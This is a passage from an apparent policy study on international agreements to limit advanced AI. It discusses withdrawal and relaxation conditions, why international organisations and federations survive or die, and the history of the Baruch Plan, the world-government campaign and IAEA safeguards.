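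Requiring a departing country to surrender its chips also makes joining riskier. A country that never joined would face the same threats if it tried to build superintelligence, but it would not have promised to give up its chips first. Governments unsure about the treaty might therefore stay out, as Helfer's analysis predicts when a treaty is very hard to leave. A government that had already joined and wanted to race would have a strong motive to cheat in secret, since giving notice would mean losing the equipment it needed.

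Enforcement would depend on who was leaving. The United States and China together could probably supervise the removal of chips from a small country. But if the United States gave notice, Chinese officials would have to oversee the dismantling of American data centres, which would require American consent. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that the parties could set up beforehand. Each side might hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, the chips might need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or important equipment might be placed in third countries, which could confiscate it. All of these would work without the departing state's cooperation, but they would also let foreign governments cripple a large part of its economy over an unrelated quarrel. A great power would need extraordinary confidence in the others to accept that.

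### Ending an agreement that has done its work

Members may also want to end an agreement because it has succeeded. Finke distinguishes this from early withdrawal and argues that a good agreement should make ending on success more likely and early withdrawal less likely. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which range from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets out criteria for members to declare its purpose met. This hardly matters for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but it matters more for limits on AI, because keeping them after the danger has passed would mean needlessly giving up medicines and economic growth.

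Finke calls a condition for loosening the limits a "relaxation condition". Ideally, the condition would be met only when advanced AI had become safe to develop, and everyone could agree on whether it had been met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the years before it preparing to develop AI rapidly once the limits were loosened. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not want to let it decide. The members could wait for a long period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. They could also wait until they had created a single international AI project, but if the project required a particular country's participation, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

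Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which the members would set up an organisation to work out what the conditions should be. At the end, they would decide whether to accept its proposals. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke would drop that right if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

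Postponing the hardest question is sensible because nobody can yet write a reliable test for safe superintelligence, and five years of restraint might produce a better one. But the agreement is vulnerable when its term ends. If extension requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to race doesn't need to withdraw or cite extraordinary events. It can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and let the limits lapse for all members at once. Finke suggests that members could instead name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. That would stop one reluctant member from blocking everyone else, but members outside the group would have to accept new terms they couldn't veto.

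## How unions of states end, adapt or become federations

A union usually survives the loss of a member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that an organisation died after only one in six withdrawals. They argue that a single departure rarely causes an organisation's death, because the remaining members can adapt the institution or band together. Several departures are more dangerous because they can remove much of the funding and leadership.

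### How often international organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had died. An organisation counted as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another organisation replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years.

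Yet Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that international organisations "very rarely die outright". Much of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Of the 218 organisations that ended, 61 were replaced by successors, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations, and another 40 merged with other organisations or were absorbed by them. The rest, which had no successor of either kind, make up only about one in five of the original 561. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that major organisations died at a considerably lower rate than minor ones, with just 21 deaths since 1815.

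The organisations that died were 23 years old on average, and 22 percent of them didn't reach their tenth year. A new organisation can expect to last longer than 23 years, because that average leaves out the survivors. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. The risk of death falls after about 30 years, perhaps because older organisations have more expertise and more people who depend on them. But the weakest organisations die first, so the old ones may have been stronger from the start.

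About 29 percent of existing international organisations ended in the 1940s. The share was 5 percent in the 1980s and rose to 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Organisations with a technical or scientific task were the least likely to end. If one counts only organisations that ended without a successor or merger, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that security organisations ended at about 1.8 times the rate of economic ones, and technical organisations at about half the rate of economic ones.

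Global organisations were also less likely to die than regional ones (28 percent compared with 41 percent). This is surprising, since small groups usually cooperate more easily. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large and varied membership brings more resources, and that when one region is in crisis, members elsewhere still need the organisation. The effect of size is hard to isolate, though, because organisations attract members when they succeed and lose them when they fail.

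Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or within about ten years of the peace. The survivors had an average of 14 members when the war began, twice as many as the organisations that ended. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations ended, while both security organisations did. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars.

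A technical task protects an international body less when armies care about the result. An international conference on railway standards formally survived the First World War. But because railways carried troops, Germany and France struggled for control, which left the conference practically deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938. A body that set safety standards for a decisive technology would probably be more like the railway conference than the postal union.

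Extensive authority helped some organisations survive, but only as long as the great powers wanted them. The European commission for the lower Danube had its own ships, police and courts, and could issue binding rules without its members' approval. After the First World War, the victors kept the commission and expelled the losers. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts in a later article that the separate international commissions for the Danube, Elbe and Oder never met again after Germany left several river conventions in November 1936, though nobody formally dissolved them.

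### Organisations that survive but do little

An organisation can hold meetings for decades without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) classified 70 economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013 as alive, zombie or dead. A living organisation met at least once a year, and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as wealth, distance and common language. A zombie still operated, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organisation was missing from the *Yearbook of International Organizations* or listed there as inactive. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

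Trade is a crude measure of success. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, achieved little in trade but later developed what many people consider the most effective peacekeeping force in Africa. Some of the zombie organisations were therefore probably useful. Still, Gray's figures show that an organisation's existence is weak evidence that it is doing its original job.

The organisations most likely to be alive were those whose staff could make policy independently and whose headquarters were in attractive cities. Gray measured attractiveness by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for living in difficult places. The extra pay was 25 percent in 2007 for Georgetown, Guyana, where the Caribbean Community has its secretariat, and a review found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. The link with independence is harder to interpret,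 because governments may give more freedom to the staff of an organisation they already intend to use.

A dormant organisation can be worth keeping because, as Gray points out, it preserves legal authority and expertise at low cost. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, set up in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when American aid wound down in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which collects data and reviews economic policy. But dormancy would be dangerous in an organisation that inspects laboratories if members kept relying on inspections that no longer found anything.

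### Federations that broke up

There have been too few federations for similar statistics, but several of them ended within living memory.

| Union | Years | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Indies Federation | 1958–62 | Jamaica voted to leave, Trinidad followed, and Britain dissolved the rest |
| Malaysia with Singapore | 1963–65 | The two governments agreed to separate |
| Soviet Union | 1922–91 | Republics declared independence, and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union over |
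| Yugoslavia | 1945–92 | Republics seceded, and the wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people |

The West Indies Federation had a very weak central government, which couldn't tax incomes for its first five years and depended on contributions from the islands. Jamaica, which had about half the population, feared that a stronger federation would tax it and interfere with its plans for industry. In September 1961, 54 percent of Jamaican voters chose to leave. Trinidad's premier, Eric Williams, remarked that "one from ten leaves nought" and took Trinidad out too.

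Singapore's membership of Malaysia lasted 23 months. The two governments quarrelled over revenue, a promised common market and the political balance between Malays and Chinese, and deadly riots broke out in 1964. The split was peaceful, and the rest of Malaysia is still a federation.

The Soviet constitution gave republics the right to secede, but the Communist Party made it impossible to use. Once Mikhail Gorbachev loosened the party's control, republics began to withhold taxes, and after a failed coup in August 1991 few people were willing to fight for the central government. In Yugoslavia, the 1974 constitution created a weak central government with a collective presidency of eight members. By 1989, allies of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević controlled four of the eight votes. The federation could therefore do little for Slovenia and Croatia, and Serbia might soon be able to use it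 against them.

Other federations have lasted much longer, including the United States since 1789, Switzerland since 1848, Canada since 1867 and Australia since 1901. Comparing them with the international organisations that died does not by itself show that federations are more durable, because states that federate often share a language, a border or an enemy, and might have stayed together under a looser arrangement. Studying only the survivors causes a similar problem. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that the large literature on why NATO survived the Cold War rarely compares it with alliances that dissolved. The comparison also depends on how death is defined. The American Confederation would count as a dead organisation, although its members replaced it with a closer union.

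### A centre too weak or too strong

A federation's centre needs enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it takes over all public authority. William Riker, a political scientist, described this basic design problem in 1964, as de Figueiredo (2005) explains in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (2007), de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast point out that solving either half of the problem makes the other half worse. A constitution can't solve it just by dividing powers on paper. Like a treaty, the federation must be self-enforcing, for the centre as well as for the members.

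States may not need a centre at all. In an earlier paper, also called *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (1997), de Figueiredo and Weingast begin with n states that repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a common good. A contribution costs 1 and produces θ, which all the states share equally. If any state fails to contribute, the others stop contributing for good. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. When δθ is below 1, the largest group that can keep cooperating is

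n* = θ(1 − δ) / (1 − δθ).

If θ is 1.2 and δ is 0.8, the largest group has six members. A state that shirks gains 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. One that cooperates gains 0.2 in every round, which also adds up to 1 because each round counts for 80 percent of the one before. With a seventh member, a state gains slightly more by shirking. If δ falls to 0.7, the largest group has only two members.

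These are upper limits because governments may be unwilling to stop cooperating forever, as Barrett argued about treaties. In a race to AGI, δ may also be low because there might be no later round, as Abraham and colleagues noted.

A centre that can detect and punish shirkers allows larger groups to cooperate, but it can also take the benefits for itself. De Figueiredo and Weingast find that it can take more when it is harder for members to leave. For example, if a state gains 10 a year from membership and would lose another 3 by leaving, the centre can take almost 13 before the state is better off leaving. They also assume that the powers a centre uses to provide common goods make leaving harder, so members can't easily combine a strong centre with freedom to leave.

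Members of a binding federation give up the threat of exit, so they need another way to restrain the centre, such as resisting together. A constitution helps by stating what counts as an abuse, so that each state can expect the others to react to the same violation. This protection is fragile if the centre can favour some members and isolate others. Russia has had trouble restraining both its regions and its centre. In the 1990s the regions withheld taxes and negotiated special deals with Moscow, and in 2004 President Vladimir Putin abolished the direct election of their governors.

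Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, argues that the differences between members often blamed for a federation's collapse are also the reason for having one, and that French- and German-speaking Swiss manage to share a federation. In Bednar's model, even identical governments have a reason to cheat. Suppose two governments each receive 0.8 for every government that complies with the constitution, and a government that doesn't comply gains an extra 1. Each gets 1.6 if both comply and 1 if neither does, but if only one complies, the other gets 1.8.

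The threat of retaliation can keep two governments to their agreement if each can see what the other is doing. But a failure caused by bad weather or incompetence can look like shirking, which makes it hard to know when to retaliate. Retaliation also does too much damage to be a useful deterrent against minor breaches, as Bednar (2012) argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism*. *The Robust Federation* (Bednar 2009) proposes combining several imperfect safeguards, such as courts, political parties and voters. These work against different violations and fail in different circumstances, so one can make up for another's failure.

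This theory explains the West Indies and Yugoslavia fairly well, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because one can nearly always describe a collapsed federation's centre as too weak or too strong. The more useful lesson is that a new federation would need courts, parties and voters that could restrain it. The American states already had elected legislatures and a common legal tradition in 1787, but a world federation would have to build most of its safeguards from scratch.

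### Changing the rules without everyone's consent

A union that lasts will eventually need to change its rules, which is difficult if every member must agree. If 27 governments each had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, there would be only a 25 percent chance that all of them would accept it. Real governments influence one another and can trade concessions, but each also knows that it can demand something in return for its vote.

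The European Union passes most legislation by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55 percent of member governments, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Tax, foreign policy and treaty changes still generally require unanimity. Governments usually look for a compromise even when they could vote, but the possibility of being outvoted makes them more willing to accept one.

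Outvoting a government doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In September 2015, a majority of EU governments voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, over the objections of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. Hungary sued and lost, but it still took none of the asylum seekers.

The Montreal Protocol combines majority rule with a right to leave. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries. The new limits bind every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. The 1987 protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. Adjustments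 in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out instead, first by 2000 and then by 1996.

The parties have always agreed on adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to losing a vote on one. A party that disliked the result could leave on a year's notice, which probably made governments more willing to accept the procedure. The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list. The parties needed an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. They agreed on it in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

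| Kind of change | Consent needed | Who is bound | Example of the time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU treaty change | Every member | Every member | Lisbon Treaty: 2 years from signature |
| EU law | Usually a qualified majority and parliament | Every member | AI Act: over 3 years from proposal |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Two-thirds to adopt, then ratification | Countries that ratify | Hydrofluorocarbons: 2 years and 3 months |
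| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with both groups | Every party | 6 months after notice |
| US constitutional amendment | Normally two-thirds of Congress, then three-quarters of states | Every state | From 100 days to 202 years after Congress acted |

How quickly a union of states adapts depends less on whether it is a federation or a coalition than on whether someone can update the technical details without reopening the founding agreement. The EU's AI Act took so long to pass that ChatGPT appeared halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the act lets the Commission change, without a new law, the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. A coalition could delegate a similar power to its secretariat. Either body would struggle with a danger outside the powers its founders gave it,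 though a federation with a broad mandate could respond by passing an ordinary law.

### When permanence preserves a mistake

A lasting union is valuable only if its rules are good or its members can correct them. Mistakes are hardest to correct when the people who benefit from them can block the change. The American Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It also gave each state an equal vote in the Senate, which no amendment may take away without that state's consent. California now has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators.

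States in a looser union can sometimes escape a bad rule by founding a new organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that this may explain why they so often replace organisations instead of reforming them, since a successor leaves out the members who would have vetoed reform. An expiry date is another way out, but only four of the 218 organisations that died did so because their founding treaty expired. One was the European Coal and Steel Community, whose 50-year treaty ended in 2002. Founders can also begin with a temporary arrangement, as those of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in 1964.

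A ban on a dangerous technology wastes benefits if it lasts too long and may allow irreversible harm if it lapses too early. A sensible constitution could therefore make prohibitions hard to repeal but let officials revise the technical limits often. However, officials with that power can also loosen the limits until the prohibition has little effect.

### Four routes from coalition towards federation

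Three of the best-known looser unions became federations, and a fourth has been moving in that direction for more than 70 years.

| Union | Looser union began | Federation began | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1781 | 1789 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 1815 | 1848 | 33 |
| Germany | 1815 | 1871 | 56 |
| European Union | 1952 | Not a federation | 74 so far |

The American route was the fastest, partly because the reformers ignored the rules. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to approve an amendment, and the states' unpaid contributions had shown how hard it was to get them all to act. The convention that met in Philadelphia in May 1787 proposed that the new Constitution take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine states had approved it. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788, and the new government began work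 in March 1789. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island ratified only in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

This method combined a minimum number of members with a disadvantage for staying outside, much like the climate clubs that economists later proposed. The other states did not conquer Rhode Island, but by leaving the old Confederation they made independence its only alternative to joining the new union.

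The Swiss cantons, loosely united by a treaty of 1815, became a federation after a civil war. Seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance in 1845, and in 1847 a majority of the cantons ordered them to dissolve it. The war that November lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. Most cantons then approved a new constitution, which took effect in September 1848 and also bound the cantons that had voted no. The defeated cantons received the same representation in the upper chamber as the winners, which may help explain why the union lasted.

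Germany's unification was more violent. The German Confederation of 1815 was a loose league, and from 1834 many of its members also belonged to a customs union led by Prussia. Several of the customs union's members still fought against Prussia in 1866. Prussia won, annexed Hanover and other states, and formed a federation with the rest of northern Germany the following year. The southern states joined during the war with France in 1870–71. Prussia had about three-fifths of the new empire's population and enough votes to block any constitutional amendment. The federation eventually failed because its central government became too strong, and in 1934 the Nazi government abolished the state parliaments.

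Six Western European countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. They signed a treaty that year to create a common army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution. The European Union has gained a currency, a powerful court and majority voting, but its members have kept their armies, control over most taxes and the right to leave. Close economic cooperation can evidently continue for decades without turning into a federation.

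### Whether outside threats create federations

Riker thought every lasting federation started as a bargain between politicians with military motives. Those who proposed the bargain wanted to expand their territory without conquest, while those who accepted it wanted protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or a share in the gains from aggression.

The history fits reasonably well with the claim that states federate when they face an outside threat. In 1787 Britain still occupied forts on American territory and Spain controlled the mouth of the Mississippi. The Swiss feared intervention by Austria and other conservative powers, and southern Germany joined Prussia while both were fighting France. The West Indies faced no comparable threat, and their federation failed within five years.

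But a threat was clearly not enough. Western Europe feared the Soviet Union in the 1950s, yet it rejected a common army and relied on NATO, an alliance. Singapore separated from Malaysia while Indonesia was still conducting an armed campaign against the federation. Both cases are consistent with Riker's claim that a threat is necessary but not sufficient. However, they show that his condition can't predict when states will federate and when they will settle for an alliance. Learning that requires studying both threatened states that federated and those that did not.

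In a more recent model, from *Trilateral Politics in Hierarchy, War, and State Formation*, whether groups unite also depends on how they would divide the costs of the union and how similar their ideologies are. This helps explain why two sets of states might react differently to the same enemy. It also makes a federation of rival great powers seem less likely, since they would disagree about both.

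A federation of the whole world would have no outside enemy. Its members might all fear the same technology, but none of the three federations above formed in response to that kind of danger. An invading army is also hard to deny, whereas states would disagree about how dangerous the technology was.

### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will emerge even without an outside enemy. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years to emerge, though his argument doesn't depend on the date. The world would pass through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state.

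In Wendt's account, two forces drive the process. People and states want others to recognise them as equals, and they fight when others refuse. Competition between states also makes weapons and wars more destructive, so this struggle becomes too damaging to continue. New technology also makes it possible to govern a larger area. Wendt argues that mutual recognition will gradually give states a common identity, as it does for individuals within a country, and that every stage before the last will be unstable. In his view, Kant and Hegel expected separate states to remain partly because they did not foresee how destructive war would become.

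Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Constructivists, including Wendt, hold that people shape international politics through their ideas and choices, and so could choose never to build a world state. Wendt answers that choices affect how and how fast a world state forms, but not whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as something of an outlier in debates where practically nobody supports a world government modelled on a coercive national one.

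The theory is also hard to test against evidence. Wendt compares the process to a puppy growing into a dog without intending to. But we know what puppies become because we have watched many of them grow up, while there is only one international system and nobody has seen it mature. The theory also sets no deadline, so the continued absence of a world state isn't strong evidence against it.

Wendt's mechanism is more plausible than his claim that a world state is inevitable. More destructive weapons do give states a reason to control violence together, but they also give them a reason to rely on deterrence, which is how the nuclear powers have mostly responded for about 80 years. Wendt also accepts that disease or death can stop a puppy from growing up. A sufficiently destructive war could similarly stop a world state from developing, long before the 100 to 200 years had passed.

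## Atomic energy from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, including on American soil. This proposal is the closest governments have come to putting a new technology under a binding authority.

In January 1946, the United Nations created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity, and one of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In seven weeks they wrote what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

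### Owning the dangerous plants

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious solution, a treaty that banned atomic weapons, let each country develop atomic power, and sent inspectors to check. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators of a legal plant meant to do with its product. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. Few able scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching and could hardly look for a factory that used a process unknown to them. A government that merely suspected its neighbour would also have a reason to start a secret programme.

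The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Governments and firms could use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, later, some power reactors, under the Authority's licence and with fuel leased from it. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants.

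This would make inspection much easier. If nobody else may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, so inspectors only have to find it.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries instead. A government that seized those on its territory would alarm other countries, and its rivals would still have similar plants on theirs. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the consultants thought it would take about a year to turn a seized plant's output into a threatening number of bombs. This design raised two terms in the earlier condition for deterrence, q × s × F ≥ g: the chance of detection (q) and the chance that punishment would still be possible (s). It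 left the penalty (F) to the members, who would presumably go to war.

The consultants were too hopeful about "denatured" fuel, which licensed power reactors would use. It would be mixed with other isotopes so that nobody could make a bomb from it without first separating them in a large plant. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium but not for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of the grade that power reactors produce. The consultants had expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

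### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences including possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and seizing the Authority's property. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offences because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he thought left too little time for debate.

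Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this addition. They thought no plan could offer absolute security, but that a reliable warning was still worth having. The proposal also reversed American policy. In 1945 the United States had supported the veto, partly because it refused to let other countries order American forces into action.

Baruch's clause would have added little to the Authority's power. The final penalty against a great power was war, as Hamilton had said of any union that legislates for states, and a majority vote would not have supplied the army to fight it. Without the clause, members could still have fought a violator under the Charter's right of self-defence, which the American delegation itself cited.

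### Which step comes first

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to begin with a ban on atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, states would also destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each state would punish violators within its own borders. A Dutch delegate, quoted in *Soviet's Proposal*, replied by listing failed weapons bans, including the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, after which all the major states had continued their research.

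The two plans put roughly the same steps in opposite orders:

| Step | American plan | Soviet plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | States ratify a treaty that creates the Authority | States sign a ban on atomic weapons |
| 2 | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | The United States destroys its bombs |
| 3 | The Authority takes over dangerous plants in stages | States pass laws against violations |
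| 4 | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | States set up international control |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists at step 2, while the United States still had its bombs and might be making more. If the plan had then collapsed, the Soviet government could not have taken back what the geologists had learned about its mines and industry. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs at step 2 and then had to hope for step 4. Wu notes that Soviet delegates admitted there was no guarantee of a second agreement.

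Moving in stages was supposed to solve this problem, because each side could make a small concession and wait for the other's. But the United States never divided its largest concession, giving up its bombs, into smaller steps or set a date for it. It would give them up only when safeguards "provided security for all participating states", a test that nobody could apply in advance. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, had argued for defining the stages clearly enough to make the plan acceptable. The consultants left the schedule to the negotiators, who never agreed on one. In 1947 the Commission could not agree on what "destroy" meant. The American delegate pointed out that taking a bomb apart left its nuclear fuel, which could go into another bomb. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

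Soviet policy shifted a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in October 1946 one of the delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko later accepted that these bodies could take routine decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet Union would allow only periodic inspections of declared plants, and its proposals hardly addressed secret ones.

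On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) called the vote "a triumph for the American plan" in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council returned the matter to the Commission in March 1947, and the Commission admitted deadlock in its third report, in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

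### Why the plan failed

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. This makes it hard to say how much any one of them mattered.

The Soviet bomb programme is probably the most important reason the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin had started a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko was not a neutral witness, but nothing in the papers the Wilson Center describes suggests that Stalin would have. The plan would also have placed the Authority's foreign staff inside the Soviet Union, whose secretive government feared that outsiders would discover its weaknesses.

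The Soviet government also had good reasons to doubt the American offer. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. It had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who took part in early American arms control negotiations, judged that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked", according to Wu. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had for the plan. The consultants were probably sincere, but it is far from certain that the United States would have gone through with the plan if Stalin had agreed.

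Baruch's veto clause probably mattered less than the two governments' disagreement about sequence or Stalin's desire for a bomb, both of which would have existed without it. Bechhoefer thought the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". But the Soviet grievance was real, because a country that could expect to lose votes by ten to two would be letting other countries decide when it had broken the law.

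The episode is therefore evidence about whether rival powers will join a binding authority when one of them has the weapon and another is close to having it. It does not show how well such an authority would work, because nobody ever built it.

### The campaign for a world government

Some people wanted to go further than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. In September 1945 Albert Einstein said that only a world government could save civilisation. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that he wanted this government to control all military matters, and that he suggested the Soviet Union write the first draft of its constitution, since the Americans and British already had the secret of the bomb. He rejected a gradual approach because the United States would keep the secret in the meantime without convincing anyone of its reasons for doing so.

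In the United States, several groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, who wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with enforceable laws. In 1949 more than a hundred members of Congress sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of American foreign policy. It did not pass, and support fell quickly after the Korean War began in 1950.

Four prominent Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, answered Einstein in a Moscow magazine in 1947. They argued that a world government would serve the capitalist powers and take away the independence their country had fought for. Einstein replied that he understood this distrust, but that unlimited national sovereignty would lead to another war under any economic system. A committee of atomic scientists that Einstein had helped found reprinted their essay with his response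 as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948).

Einstein had the better argument about war, but he did not resolve his critics' objection. They expected to be a permanent minority, and a world parliament would have made that worse. Bertrand Russell, who also favoured world government, wrote to Einstein in November 1947 that trying to conciliate Russia was "useless". Einstein preferred to attract it. In letters from 1948 quoted in History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*, he hoped that the Russians would join out of "pure self-interest" once they saw that aggression gained them nothing. This approach relied on outsiders eventually wanting to join, but the federalists could offer Stalin little that he wanted more than a bomb.

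### What states accepted instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. States kept their mines and enrichment plants, and accepted roughly the arrangement that the consultants had rejected in 1946.

Most of the IAEA's inspections now rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. As Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the others promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no timetable. The treaty avoided the dispute over sequence that had blocked the Baruch Plan, because nobody had to disarm first, but it left its members permanently unequal.

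Safeguards work much like a financial audit. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they count, weigh and film. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go into a bomb almost directly, the IAEA aims to detect a loss within about a month. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's 35-member board can report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

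Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site inspectors had been visiting for years. The earlier inspections had missed it because they covered only declared material. The consultants had wanted to remove this weakness by making all national enrichment illegal.

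In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires states that join to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It also gives inspectors access to more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. However, the states that worry inspectors most can decline to join. Iran, for example, signed in 2003 but never ratified.

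Six Western European countries had gone further among themselves by founding Euratom in 1957. Its treaty makes their common institutions the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, though companies may use what they have lawfully acquired. If a plant refuses entry to Euratom's inspectors, the European Commission can seek an order from the Court of Justice. The Commission can also punish companies directly, and in 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months over a mistaken shipment of uranium to the United States. This is the kind of power over firms that Hamilton wanted for a federal government. But Euratom's safeguards do not cover material meant for defence, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 while a member.

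### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

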